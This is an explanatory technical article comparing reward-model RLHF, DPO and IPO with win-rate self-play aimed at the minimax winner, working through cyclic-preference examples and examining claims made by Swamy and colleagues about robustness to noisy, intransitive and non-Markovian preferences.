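# Training on win rates instead of a reward model: is it more robust to noisy, cyclic and history-dependent preferences?

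## Background: comparisons, reward models and the robustness claim

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements about which of two outputs is better. Researchers developed its modern form on simulated robots and Atari games and later used it to turn language models into assistants. Most versions convert the judgements into a numerical score for each output, called the reward, and train the system to produce high-scoring outputs. A smaller group of methods use no such score and instead reward an output for how often it is preferred to other outputs. Supporters of these win-rate methods argue that they cope better with preferences that are noisy, form a cycle, or depend on a whole course of behaviour. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) makes that case for all three.

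A policy is the system being trained, treated as a probability distribution over possible responses to a prompt for a language model, or over possible actions in the current state for a robot. A robot's trajectory is the whole sequence of states and actions in one attempt at a task.

### From comparisons to a preference function

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game. The contractors could prefer one clip, call the two equally good, or say that they could not compare them, and the researchers left out the pairs that could not be compared. An average answer took three to five seconds, so an experiment needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. With language models, raters compare texts. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in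 *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired 40 contractors to rank several responses to the same prompt. According to *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023), developers often break such rankings into pairs of one chosen and one rejected response, which discards information about how much better the chosen response was.

Raters disagree partly because many pairs have no clear right answer, especially when the two outputs are similar. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes significant disagreement even between labelers who understood the task the same way and were trying to be consistent. It is therefore natural to estimate the probability that a rater prefers response y to response y' for a given prompt. This is the preference function, P(y beats y'). *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos,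 Valko and colleagues, 2024) treats the rater as a randomly drawn human. A value of 0.7 could then mean that 70% of people always pick y, or that every person picks y 70% of the time. Only the second case, where individual people are inconsistent, is noise in the ordinary sense.

Since a win for one response is a loss for the other, P(y beats y') = 1 − P(y' beats y). It is often handier to work with the margin,

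m(y, y') = 2P(y beats y') − 1,

which runs from −1 (y always loses) through 0 (an even split) to +1 (y always wins). If 75% of raters prefer y, the margin is +0.5. In this form the symmetry becomes m(y, y') = −m(y', y), a property called antisymmetry, and every response has a margin of 0 against itself.

The definition allows the preference function to take any value between 0 and 1 on each pair of responses, regardless of its values on other pairs. Ten responses form 45 pairs, so the function has 45 values that can vary independently. A majority may therefore prefer a to b, b to c, and c to a.

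### The standard pipeline

Ouyang and colleagues trained their models in three steps, and most later work follows the same plan.

1. Contractors write examples of good responses, and the developers fine-tune a language model to imitate them. The result usually serves as the reference policy, the starting model to which later training stays close.
2. Raters compare responses, and the developers fit a reward model, a network that takes one response and returns a single score.
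3. A reinforcement learning algorithm, commonly proximal policy optimisation (PPO), adjusts the policy so that its responses earn higher scores.

The reward model needs some assumption that connects scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, still describe as the dominant approach. If r(y) is the score of response y, the model sets

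P(y beats y') = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(y')))).

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in scores. A one-point lead gives a win probability of about 73%, and a two-point lead gives about 88%. Christiano and colleagues compare this model to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference between two ratings predicts the result of a game. To fit the scores, developers minimise the average of −log P(chosen beats rejected) over the recorded comparisons. Adding the same constant to every score for a prompt does not change the probabilities, because they depend only on differences in scores.

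The Bradley–Terry model already includes randomness. It assumes that raters sometimes pick the response with the lower score, and more often when the scores are close. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) therefore presents it as a model of a noisy or unreliable rater. Christiano and colleagues added a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, because people make some mistakes even when one clip is far better. Noise in human labels is therefore not enough to show that a win-rate method has an advantage.

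The other feature is rigidity. Bradley–Terry describes ten responses with ten scores, which have only nine free differences, while the preference function has 45 free numbers. According to Pukdee and colleagues, the scores suffice exactly when each response y can be assigned a positive number h(y) such that the odds of y beating y' equal h(y)/h(y'). The odds multiplied around any loop must then come to 1. If a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each at odds of two to one, the product is 8, so no set of scores can reproduce these preferences.

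Developers can still fit a Bradley–Terry model to such data. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the result is the Bradley–Terry model closest to the true preference function, where closeness is the average error across pairs (a Kullback–Leibler divergence), weighted by how often each pair occurs in the data. In the two-to-one cycle, if all pairs are equally common, the closest model gives all three responses the same score and predicts an even split for every pair. If the pair frequencies are unequal, the scores differ even though the raters' preferences are unchanged. One of Munos and colleagues' objections to reward models is that the scores depend on which policy generated the responses that raters compared.

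In the last step the policy π does not maximise the score alone. The usual objective is

average of r(y) under π − β × KL(π, π₀),

where π₀ is the reference policy and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far π has moved from π₀. The coefficient β sets the price of moving. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the policy near the kind of responses on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer. The best policy under this objective has a simple form, with π(y) proportional to π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β).

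Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, solves this formula for the score. This gives r(y) = β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) plus a term that is the same for every response to the prompt. Bradley–Terry uses only differences between scores, so the common term cancels. Developers can then put the policy's own probabilities into the Bradley–Terry loss and train the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. DPO still gives each response a score, β log(π(y)/π₀(y)), and Rafailov and colleagues say that their procedure is equivalent to fitting a Bradley–Terry model in another parameterisation. DPO therefore can't represent a cycle any better than the standard pipeline can.

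### Rewarding a response for its wins

Swamy and colleagues instead sample several trajectories from the current policy, have a rater or a model compare them in pairs, and reward each trajectory with the share of its comparisons that it wins. If a policy produces five responses and one of them beats three of the other four, its reward is 0.75, or +0.5 as a margin. In general, the reward of y is the average of m(y, y') over responses y' from the same policy. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can then use this reward in place of a score.

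This reward is also a single number per response, but it depends on the opponents as well as the response. As the policy improves, so do the opponents, and a response that won nine comparisons in ten early in training may later win only half. Antisymmetry also means that the policy's average margin against its own samples is always zero, so a developer cannot use the average reward to check whether training is working.

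The opponent can be a fixed policy or the current one. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) describes identity preference optimisation (IPO) as maximising the win rate against a fixed policy. Swamy and colleagues use self-play, training the policy against its own samples, aiming to find the minimax winner, which is the policy with the highest worst-case win rate across opponents.

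### Two meanings of "reward-model-free"

Swamy and colleagues say that their approach eliminates reward models. This could mean that training goes from comparisons to a policy without an intermediate scalar score, or, more strongly, that it uses no learned model of the raters.

The stronger meaning holds only if a person or program can judge new comparisons during training. Swamy and colleagues met this condition in their experiments by specifying rules that the algorithm could query for preferences at any time. People usually cannot compare responses as fast as a language model produces them. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes online RLHF, where developers gather new comparisons during training, from offline RLHF, where they have only a fixed dataset. In the offline case, a win-rate method needs a preference model, a network that takes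 two responses and estimates the probability that raters prefer one to the other. Swamy and colleagues describe this variant but do not test it. Munos and colleagues base their whole method on a preference model, and *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) describes one that simulates human raters, an eight-billion-parameter language model trained on about 700,000 preference pairs. Another common choice is to have an off-the-shelf language model judge the pair, which also replaces the raters with a learned model.

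For language models, then, "reward-model-free" normally means that a method doesn't use scalar scores. This is an advantage because a preference model can represent any preference function that a reward model can, and also cyclic preferences. But the preference model is still estimated from finite data, and a policy can exploit its errors. It also takes more computation to use, because scoring a response requires at least one other response to compare it with.

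### What the robustness claim says

Swamy and colleagues write in their abstract that their method "provably handles non-Markovian, intransitive, and stochastic preferences". They go further in the caption of their first figure, where they say they prove and validate empirically that the method is "more robust to intransitive, non-Markovian, and noisy preferences than prior works". In the introduction, they argue that it is robust to all three because framing the problem as a game between two policies removes the reward model.

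The paper's own summary table is narrower, comparing four kinds of algorithm on only two properties. These are resistance to compounding errors, the small early deviations that carry a policy into situations its training data did not cover, and the ability to handle intransitive preferences. The self-play method passes on both, PPO with a reward model fails on intransitivity, and DPO fails on both. The table has no column for noise or non-Markovian preferences. The experiments on noise also count against the caption. When the researchers flipped preference labels at random, their method matched the reward model in some environments and did noticeably worse in others. They had expected this, because fitting a reward model averages over many noisy labels.

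Part of the trouble is that "robust" can mean at least three things here.

Robustness can mean that a solution still exists when preferences are cyclic. In a cycle, no response beats all the others, so there is no single best response. But a minimax winner exists for every preference function, and it has a win rate of at least 50% against any opponent. This is a mathematical property of the target, so it holds whether or not a given training run reaches that target.

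Robustness can mean stability, in the sense that the solution barely moves when the data change a little. Munos and colleagues give an example with three responses and three groups of raters whose combined preferences form a cycle. If one group is slightly smaller than a third of the population, a policy that maximises the Bradley–Terry score always picks one response, and if the group is slightly larger, it always picks another. The minimax winner's probabilities shift only a little away from a third each. Swamy and colleagues argue for stability with a simpler case, in which two options each please half the population and a small estimation error leads a reward-trained policy to choose one almost exclusively. This example is weak support, because the minimax winner also chooses the favoured option every time if the estimate comes out at 50.5% to 49.5%. A KL penalty softens the jump even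 with a reward model. The score gap is only 0.02, so with β = 0.1 and a reference policy that gives both options equal probability, the split is about 55 to 45.

Finally, the robustness claim can mean that, under noisy or cyclic labels, a policy trained on win rates performs better on some measure than one trained with a reward model. Only experiments can settle that, and the answer depends on the measure, because win rate against a particular opponent and a hidden true reward may rank two policies differently.

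A theorem that establishes existence, stability or performance does not establish the other two. There are three claims to test. The first, about noise, is that win-rate training is less affected by random errors in individual labels and by errors in the learned preferences. The second, about cycles, is that it gives a sensible answer when raters prefer a to b, b to c, and c to a. This matters in practice only if such cycles are common enough and the minimax winner is a good response to them. The third, about history, is that it can learn non-Markovian preferences, which are preferences over whole trajectories that cannot be expressed as a sum of scores for single steps, each depending only on the current state and action.

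## Win rate against whom: fixed opponents and the minimax winner

Whether win-rate training can respond to cyclic preferences depends on the choice of opponent. Against a fixed opponent, a policy's win rate is just the average of a score for each response, so the cycles are averaged out, much as they are with a reward model. Against an opponent that adapts to the policy, training becomes a game whose solution is the minimax winner.

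A small example from a proof by Swamy and colleagues shows the difference. A prompt has three possible responses, a, b and c. Raters prefer a to b 70% of the time, always prefer b to c, and always prefer c to a. These preferences form a cycle, with margins m(a, b) = +0.4, m(b, c) = +1 and m(c, a) = +1.

### A fixed opponent gives each response a score

Let the opponent be a fixed distribution μ over responses. The win rate of a single response y against it is

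r(y) = average of P(y beats y') over responses y' drawn from μ.

A policy's win rate against μ is the average of r(y) over the policy's responses, which is the same kind of quantity as expected reward in the standard pipeline. Since each response has a single score, the scores can't represent cyclic preferences. Without a KL penalty, the best policy always gives the response with the highest r(y), unless several responses tie.

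Suppose the opponent picks a, b and c with equal probability. If we count a response against itself as a tie, a scores (0.5 + 0.7 + 0)/3 = 0.4, b scores 0.6 and c scores 0.5. The best policy therefore always picks b, although 70% of raters prefer a to b. If the opponent always picks a, the best policy always picks c and wins every comparison. The best choice is a against an opponent that always picks b, and b against one that always picks c. Any of the three responses can therefore be best, depending on the opponent, even though the raters' preferences stay the same.

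Identity preference optimisation (IPO) trains a policy on this kind of objective. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, derive it from a broader family:

average of Ψ(P(y beats y')) − τ × KL(π, π₀).

Here y comes from the policy π, y' comes from μ, Ψ is any non-decreasing function, and τ sets how strongly the objective penalizes moving away from the reference policy π₀, as β did earlier. If the Bradley–Terry model holds and Ψ(q) is the log-odds log(q/(1 − q)), the best policy is the same as for reinforcement learning with a reward model and for DPO. IPO sets Ψ(q) = q, so the first term is the plain win rate against μ. Its best policy has π(y) proportional to π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/τ), the same formula as before, except that r(y) is now the win rate of y against μ instead of the learned reward. Azar and colleagues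 note that a developer could reach this policy by running ordinary RLHF with this win rate as the reward.

Azar and colleagues wanted to prevent overfitting rather than handle cycles. If raters always prefer y to y', Bradley–Terry can fit this only with an infinite gap between the two scores, and the best policy then never produces y', however large τ is. Small samples make this common. When the true preference is 80%, three comparisons all favour the same response about half the time, so the preference looks certain in the data. Win rates can't exceed 1, so under IPO the odds between two responses can change from their starting value by a factor of at most exp(1/τ), and the penalty still limits the policy. Azar and colleagues add that ordinary RLHF may have this problem less than DPO, because in practice a reward network underfits and returns finite scores.

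IPO also needs no reinforcement learning. For each recorded comparison, the developer computes

h = log(π(chosen)/π₀(chosen)) − log(π(rejected)/π₀(rejected))

and minimises the average of (h − 1/(2τ))². Every comparison pulls h towards the same target in favour of the chosen response. Where raters disagree, the pulls partly cancel, and with enough data the gap between any two responses settles at (r(y) − r(y'))/τ. This works because both responses in each pair come from μ, which means that the opponent in IPO is the policy that generated the dataset. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) writes the solution as a function of the preferences, the sampling policy and the reference policy, to keep the effects of the last two apart. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) treats the common special case where they are the same model. A developer who trains on comparisons between some other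 model's outputs has therefore also chosen that model as the opponent, perhaps without meaning to.

With a uniform opponent, a uniform reference policy and τ = 0.1, IPO's best policy in the example picks b 67% of the time, c 24% and a 9%. Changing τ changes how far apart these probabilities are, but not their order.

Munos and colleagues point out that maximising the average Bradley–Terry reward need not maximise the win rate against a fixed opponent, even when the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right. Suppose the opponent's responses all have a reward of 0. A policy whose responses all have a reward of 1 wins 73% of the time. Another policy, whose responses have a reward of −1 half the time and +4 the other half, has a higher average reward of 1.5 but wins only 63% of the time. Raising the reward of a response that is already almost certain to win barely increases the win rate. The difference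 matters whenever a penalty or a limited model stops the policy from always giving the top response.

Best-of-n sampling also has a natural fixed opponent, a single response from the reference policy. The method draws n responses from that policy and returns the one with the highest score from a reward model. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, judge the method by its win rate against the single response. If the scores are accurate and never tie, this win rate is n/(n + 1), or 80% for four samples, because the method loses only when the opponent's response is the best of all n + 1. Earlier theoretical work had found best-of-n suboptimal when judged by expected reward. Sriraman and Block prove that, judged by win rate, it is optimal for a suitable n, under mild conditions on the reward model and the reference policy. If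 n is very large, best-of-n still exploits the reward model's errors.

Their analysis cannot cover best-of-n under cyclic preferences, because they count a response as winning when its true reward is higher, and a scalar reward rules out cycles. In the three-response example, if the scores ranked b first, best-of-n with a large n would return b almost every time. That policy wins 60% of its comparisons with the uniform reference but loses 70% of its comparisons with a.

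### The minimax winner

Now let the opponent know the policy and choose the strongest reply to it. A policy that always picks b then faces a, and wins 30%. Policies that always pick a or always pick c do worse still, since each has an opponent against which it never wins. The minimax winner is the policy that does best under this test:

π* = the policy π that maximises the minimum, over all opponents π', of P(π beats π').

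Here P(π beats π') is the probability that raters prefer a response drawn from π to one drawn from π'. A win rate against a mixture is an average of win rates against single responses, so no mixture is a stronger opponent than the strongest single response. Testing a candidate against each response in turn is therefore enough to check it.

In the example, suppose the policy picks a, b and c with probabilities w(a), w(b) and w(c). Its average margins are

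- against a: w(c) − 0.4 w(b)
- against b: 0.4 w(a) − w(c)
- against c: w(b) − w(a).

All three margins are zero when w(a) = w(b) and w(c) = 0.4 w(a). Since the probabilities add up to 1, w(a) = w(b) = 5/12 and w(c) = 1/6. Any other choice makes at least one margin negative, so this is the only minimax winner.

| Policy | against a | against b | against c | against a uniform mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
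| always a | 50% | 70% | 0% | 40% |
| always b | 30% | 50% | 100% | 60% |
| always c | 100% | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| uniform mix | 60% | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| minimax winner | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

In a three-way cycle like this one, each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. Response c gets the smallest share because a's margin over b is the smallest. The minimax winner's expected win rate is never below 50%, but here it is exactly 50% against every opponent, lower than the 60% that b achieves against the uniform mix. These win rates don't show whether the guarantee is worth giving up that 60%, or whether people want an answer that varies at random.

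*Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues, 2015) shows why a minimax winner always exists when the set of responses is finite. The comparison can be treated as a game in which two players each choose a distribution over responses. The first player's gain is the average margin, and the second player's is its negative. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, there is a value V such that the first player can guarantee an average margin of at least V, and the second can hold the first to at most V. The most the second player can guarantee is therefore −V. Since both players have the same options and the margin is antisymmetric, they can guarantee the same amount. Hence V = −V, so V = 0. Some distribution therefore has an average margin of at least zero, and so a win rate of at least 50%, against every opponent. No policy can guarantee more, because an opponent can always copy it and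 draw even.

The argument needs randomisation, but not transitivity or a reward function. Without randomisation, the best win rate that any policy can guarantee in the example is 30%. Swamy and colleagues use a more general minimax theorem to cover infinite sets of policies, provided the set is compact and convex (roughly, that it contains every mixture of its members). They also prove that both players can use the same distribution, which they need for self-play.

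The guarantee covers only the opponents in the game. Dudík and colleagues work with a limited set of policies, such as all decision trees, and compare two policies by their average result over the situations that arise. Their winner is a distribution over these policies. It wins at least half the time on average against each of them, but it can lose badly in a particular situation, and it may lose to a policy outside the set. If a policy can choose its responses to each prompt independently, each prompt can be treated as a separate game, and the guarantee of winning at least half the time holds for every prompt. A language model uses the same parameters for all prompts, so in practice it may have only the weaker guarantee, which holds on average.

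The minimax winner is much older than its use in machine learning. Swamy and colleagues trace it to social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, and cite Germain Kreweras (1965) and Peter Fishburn (1984), among others. Social choice theorists usually call it a maximal lottery. Dudík and colleagues named it the von Neumann winner, with in mind search engines that compare two rankings of results by watching which one users click on. Munos and colleagues call it the Nash equilibrium of the preference model. A different voting rule, also called minimax, picks the single option whose worst defeat is mildest. In the example, that rule would choose b.

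Voting theorists call a response that beats every other a Condorcet winner. Dudík and colleagues note that if there is one, always giving that response is the only minimax winner. When the Bradley–Terry model holds and a single response has the highest score, that response is the Condorcet winner, so maximising the reward and solving the game lead to the same policy if there is no KL penalty.

### Why Bradley–Terry scores follow average win rates

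Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that Bradley–Terry scores rank responses by Borda score, even when the Bradley–Terry model does not hold. A response's Borda score is its average win rate against all the alternatives, weighted equally. The result assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a score function that can give any response any score.

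Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. If σ is the logistic function, the slope of the Bradley–Terry loss with respect to r(y) is proportional to the average, over opponents z, of

σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y beats z).

At the best fit the slope is zero, so the model's predicted average win rate for y equals y's actual average win rate. If the opponents' fitted scores are held fixed, a response's predicted average win rate rises with its own score, because a higher score raises its predicted chance of beating each opponent. The fitted scores therefore rank responses in the same order as their Borda scores. Halpern and colleagues trace the equality of predicted and actual averages back to Ernst Zermelo, whose work predates Bradley and Terry's.

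The proof also works when developers draw both responses in each pair independently from some other distribution. The scores then rank responses by their average win rate against that distribution, which is the fixed-opponent score r(y). So a Bradley–Terry reward model and IPO, given the same unlimited comparisons for a prompt, put the responses in the same order. They differ in the gaps between the scores, and so in how strongly they favour the top response.

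In the three-response example with equally common pairs, the conditions for the best fit are

- σ(r(a) − r(b)) + σ(r(a) − r(c)) = 0.7
- σ(r(b) − r(a)) + σ(r(b) − r(c)) = 1.3
- σ(r(c) − r(a)) + σ(r(c) − r(b)) = 1.

With r(c) fixed at 0, the solution is about −0.42 for a and +0.42 for b. The fitted model predicts that b beats a about 70% of the time, but a actually beats b 70% of the time. It also predicts that b beats c about 60% of the time and that c beats a equally often, but b always beats c and c always beats a. The model matches each response's average win rate while getting all three pairwise win rates wrong.

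The order depends on how often raters compare each pair. If they compare a with b more than two and a half times as often as they compare each of the other pairs, the best fit puts a above b. At exactly two and a half times, all three scores are equal. Adding an exact copy of a to the set can also change the order. The equally weighted average win rates become 42.5% for each copy of a, 52.5% for b and 62.5% for c, so c replaces b at the top. Dudík and colleagues point out that copies do not affect the minimax winner in this way. In this example, the two copies of a share its original probability of 5/12, while b and c keep theirs. Halpern and colleagues consider the effect of copies a practical concern for language models, which produce many rewordings of the same answer.

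Bradley–Terry training and the minimax winner can also favour different responses when there is no cycle. Suppose that a beats both b and c 51% of the time, while b always beats c. Majorities rank the three consistently, with a first, and the minimax winner is always a. But b has an average win rate of about 66% and a has only 51%, so the Bradley–Terry fit puts b first. The minimax winner is a because a bare majority prefers it to b, while b gets the higher fitted score because it always beats c. Many people would find b the more sensible choice. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda ranking as favouring broad acceptability, with the standard objection that it can favour bland responses over distinctive ones.

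### Testing the proof that reward models miss the minimax winner

Swamy and colleagues' Theorem 2.4 states that, for some preference function and some reference policy, neither RLHF with a reward model nor DPO has the minimax winner as its optimal policy. Their informal argument ignores the KL penalty. With three responses, either one has the highest reward, or two or all three tie for it. A policy that divides its probability equally among tied responses can't produce a mixture such as 5/12, 5/12, 1/6. The full proof includes the penalty and uses the a, b, c example with a uniform reference policy.

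For RLHF, they argue that the fitted reward is highest at b, and they set the scores of a, b and c to 0, 1 and 0. The optimal policy then gives a and c the same probability for every β, whereas the minimax winner gives them 5/12 and 1/6. But the equal scores for a and c are wrong. The actual fit puts c above a, and the correct scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, are 0, 1 and 0.5.

The conclusion still holds with the correct scores. If the reference policy is uniform, the probabilities of a, b and c are proportional to exp(−0.42/β), exp(0.42/β) and 1. So b is always more likely than c, and c more likely than a, whereas the minimax winner picks a and b equally often. With β = 1, the trained policy picks a 21% of the time, b 48% and c 31%, and it wins 38% of the time against b. With β = 0.1, it picks b 98% of the time and wins about 31% of the time against a. In both cases, its worst-case win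 rate is below the untrained uniform policy's 40%.

DPO has the same optimum as RLHF even when the Bradley–Terry model does not hold, as Azar and colleagues note, so it produces the same policies as in the previous paragraph. Swamy and colleagues, who consider the exact solution difficult to analyse, show that the uniform policy has a lower DPO loss than the minimax winner, so DPO can never select the minimax winner. The minimax winner makes a and b each two and a half times as likely as c. This agrees with the raters about b and c but contradicts them about c and a, and the contradiction raises the logistic loss more than the agreement lowers it.

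The proof also uses the term "Copeland winner" in an unusual way. Swamy and colleagues call b the unique Copeland winner and describe reward-based training as akin to finding such winners. Dudík and colleagues define the Copeland winner as the option that wins the most pairwise contests, and in this example all three responses tie with one win each. Swamy and colleagues' formula instead adds up margins, so it selects the option with the highest Borda score. The difference in definitions does not matter in an earlier example of theirs, where every comparison is unanimous or evenly split, because the sum of margins is then wins minus losses.

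The usual Copeland rule does apply to some reward models. Halpern and colleagues report that many developers reduce the raters' votes on each pair to a single majority label before fitting the model. In the example, this turns the 70% preference for a over b into a certain one. All three Bradley–Terry scores are then equal, and training leaves the uniform reference policy unchanged. The minimax winner of the simplified preferences is also uniform. But under the raters' real preferences, this policy wins only 40% of its comparisons with b. Discarding the size of the majority can therefore harm a game-based method too.

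Theorem 2.4 shows only that the two targets can differ, which one example is enough to prove. It doesn't show how often they differ or how much a user would lose. It also doesn't separate reward models from win-rate methods in general, because IPO with a uniform opponent ranks the responses b, c, a for every τ and so misses the minimax winner too. The important distinction is whether the opponent stays fixed while the policy changes. Swamy and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF or DPO may also reach the minimax winner on average if developers keep collecting comparisons between the current policy's own responses and refit the reward model often enough.

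## How self-play looks for the minimax winner

One way to find the minimax winner is to train two policies against each other and reward each for beating the other. Swamy and colleagues point out that this adversarial training is often unstable, and that two large models may not fit in memory. They prove that one policy can play both sides, but their proof covers the average of all the policies that training produces. Developers usually deploy a single policy, typically the last. When preferences are cyclic, the last policy can be far from the minimax winner even if the average is close to it.

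### The self-play update

For one prompt with a finite list of responses, the update in round t is

πₜ₊₁(y) proportional to πₜ(y) × exp(η × m(y, πₜ)),

where m(y, πₜ) is the average margin of response y over responses drawn from the current policy πₜ, and η is the step size. Responses that beat the current policy become more likely, and responses that lose to it become less likely. Game theorists call this rule Hedge, or multiplicative weights. It is a form of mirror descent, because πₜ₊₁ is also the policy π that maximises its average margin over πₜ minus KL(π, πₜ)/η. This KL term only limits the length of each step. Over many rounds the policy can still move far from the reference policy.

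The practical version estimates the margins from samples. For a robot, the algorithm runs the current policy once, compares the trajectory with a queue of recent ones (usually 10 to 100), and takes the average margin as the reward. It divides this reward equally among the trajectory's steps and passes it to a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The new trajectory then replaces the oldest one in the queue, so the opponent is in effect a mixture of recent policies. For a language model, the algorithm draws at least two responses to each prompt and compares them with one another. A queue wouldn't work here because responses to different prompts are not comparable.

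Self-play needs many comparisons. In one set of robot experiments, Swamy and colleagues count about a million for self-play and 2.5 million for the reward-model method they tested alongside it.

### Why one player is enough

The proof uses regret. After T rounds, an algorithm's regret, Reg(T), is the total margin the best fixed policy would have earned against the same opponents, minus the total the algorithm earned. An algorithm is no-regret if Reg(T)/T shrinks to zero whatever the opponents do. Hedge and gradient descent both qualify. Swamy and colleagues' Theorem 2.3 then follows in four steps.

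1. Let two copies of a no-regret algorithm play each other. Over the whole run, each does almost as well as the best fixed reply to the other's average policy. Neither player could therefore gain much by switching to a different policy, so the two average policies are close to an equilibrium. This is a known result by Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire.
2. Start both copies from the same policy. Because the margin is antisymmetric, any response earns the same reward whichever side it plays for.
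3. The copies now have the same policy, the same rewards and the same update rule, so their next policies are also the same. By induction they never differ. If the algorithm uses random numbers, the copies can share them.
4. The second copy adds nothing, and a single policy that plays against itself produces the same sequence.

By the theorem, the average policy is a 2Reg(T)/T-approximate minimax winner. Each of the two players could still improve its margin by at most Reg(T)/T, and 2Reg(T)/T is the sum of these two limits. The average policy therefore wins at least 50% − Reg(T)/(2T) of its comparisons with any opponent.

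The same result follows more quickly from the fact that a policy's average margin against itself is zero. In self-play, the algorithm's total margin is therefore zero, so its regret is the total margin that the best fixed policy would have had against the whole sequence of policies. Dividing by T gives that policy's margin over the average policy.

For Hedge, regret grows like √T, so the error shrinks like 1/√T. Swamy and colleagues give the bound 8H√(log|A|/T) for a task with H steps and |A| possible actions per step. For a single choice among three responses, this guarantees a worst-case win rate of 49% after about 44,000 rounds, although convergence may be faster in practice. The bound assumes that the algorithm uses exact win rates. If it uses individual sampled comparisons instead, the error still shrinks like 1/√T, up to logarithmic factors, for a finite set of policies.

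Swamy and colleagues also prove a faster rate, of about N/(ΔT) for N policies, when one policy beats every other by a margin greater than Δ and no margin among the others exceeds Δ. This condition is stricter than their description of it, which is that a reward function explains the preferences. Suppose three responses have Bradley–Terry scores of 3, 2 and 0. The first beats the second by a margin of 0.46, but the second beats the third by 0.76, so the condition fails. Self-play may still converge quickly in this case, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

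### The average policy and the last policy

Rock-paper-scissors shows how much the average policy and the last policy can differ. The minimax winner picks each option a third of the time. Suppose self-play starts with rock at 50% and paper and scissors at 25% each, and uses exact margins and a step size of 1.

| Policy | rock | paper | scissors | lowest win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 50% | 25% | 25% | 38%, against paper |
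| after 4 updates | 21% | 61% | 18% | 30%, against scissors |
| after 9 updates | 14% | 10% | 76% | 17%, against rock |
| after 14 updates | 87% | 7% | 7% | 10%, against paper |
| average of all 15 policies | 37% | 27% | 36% | 46%, against rock |

Rock is common at first, so paper wins and becomes common. That favours scissors, and then rock again. Each swing is larger than the one before. The average of the 15 policies is nearly unbeatable, but the last policy loses 90% of its comparisons with paper.

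A smaller step size slows the outward spiral but doesn't reverse it. Suppose the minimax winner π* gives every response a positive probability. It then ties with every opponent, and each update increases KL(π*, πₜ) by the logarithm of the average of exp(η × m(y, πₜ)) over responses drawn from πₜ. The average of m(y, πₜ) is zero because a policy ties with itself. Since the exponential function curves upwards, the average of the exponentials is greater than 1, and the update moves the policy further from the minimax winner, unless every margin is zero.

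This problem doesn't arise when there is a clear winner, because the last policy itself then concentrates on that winner, as Swamy and colleagues show in their proof of the faster rate. The gap between the average and the last policy matters when the minimax winner has to mix several responses, as it does in the cyclic case that motivates self-play.

The practical algorithm returns the single policy that does best on validation data, which is not the average policy and may not be the last one. With cyclic preferences, this choice depends on the opponent used for validation, and there may be no good policy to choose. In the rock-paper-scissors run, all three later policies in the table have a lower worst-case win rate than the starting policy. Swamy and colleagues mention in footnotes that other no-regret algorithms would make the last policy converge, but they do not use these algorithms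 in their experiments and leave last-policy convergence from sampled comparisons to future work.

A developer could deploy the average by saving every policy and picking one at random for each prompt. Averaging the networks' weights would not have the same effect, because a network's output probabilities are not a linear function of its weights. Most authors think saving every policy would take too much storage for language models. However, *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) notes that training often lasts only about three rounds, in which case keeping all the policies is feasible.

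The circling also occurs in trained systems and in the self-play methods built for language models. *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports that the last policy from standard deep reinforcement learning methods converged poorly on Kuhn poker, a very small version of the card game. *COMAL* (Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues, 2026) tests several methods on three responses, a, b and c, where b beats a 90% of the time, c beats b 90% of the time and a beats c 80% of the time. The minimax winner picks a, b and c with probabilities 4/11, 3/11 and 4/11. Repeated DPO, repeated IPO and SPPO, a language-model version of the self-play update, all circled and moved away from it.

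### Two experiments with cyclic preferences

Swamy and colleagues ran two experiments on cycles, and in both they looked at behaviour over the whole of training.

In the first, three groups of raters choose among three options. Each group prefers one option to another and is indifferent about the other comparisons. Together, the groups' preferences form a cycle. The researchers varied the group sizes, which changes the minimax winner, and trained each method for 50 million steps, with a queue of 1,000 for self-play. They report that self-play found the minimax winner almost exactly, while the reward-model method typically settled on a single option. The reward-model method was hard to tune on this problem, because it settled early on an arbitrary option with less frequent reward updates and a weaker incentive to randomise, and became unstable with more frequent updates.

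The reported probabilities are averages over all 50 million steps. Theorem 2.3 is also about the average, but a policy that circled the minimax winner throughout training would give the same result. The experiment therefore doesn't show that self-play produced any single policy with the right mixture.

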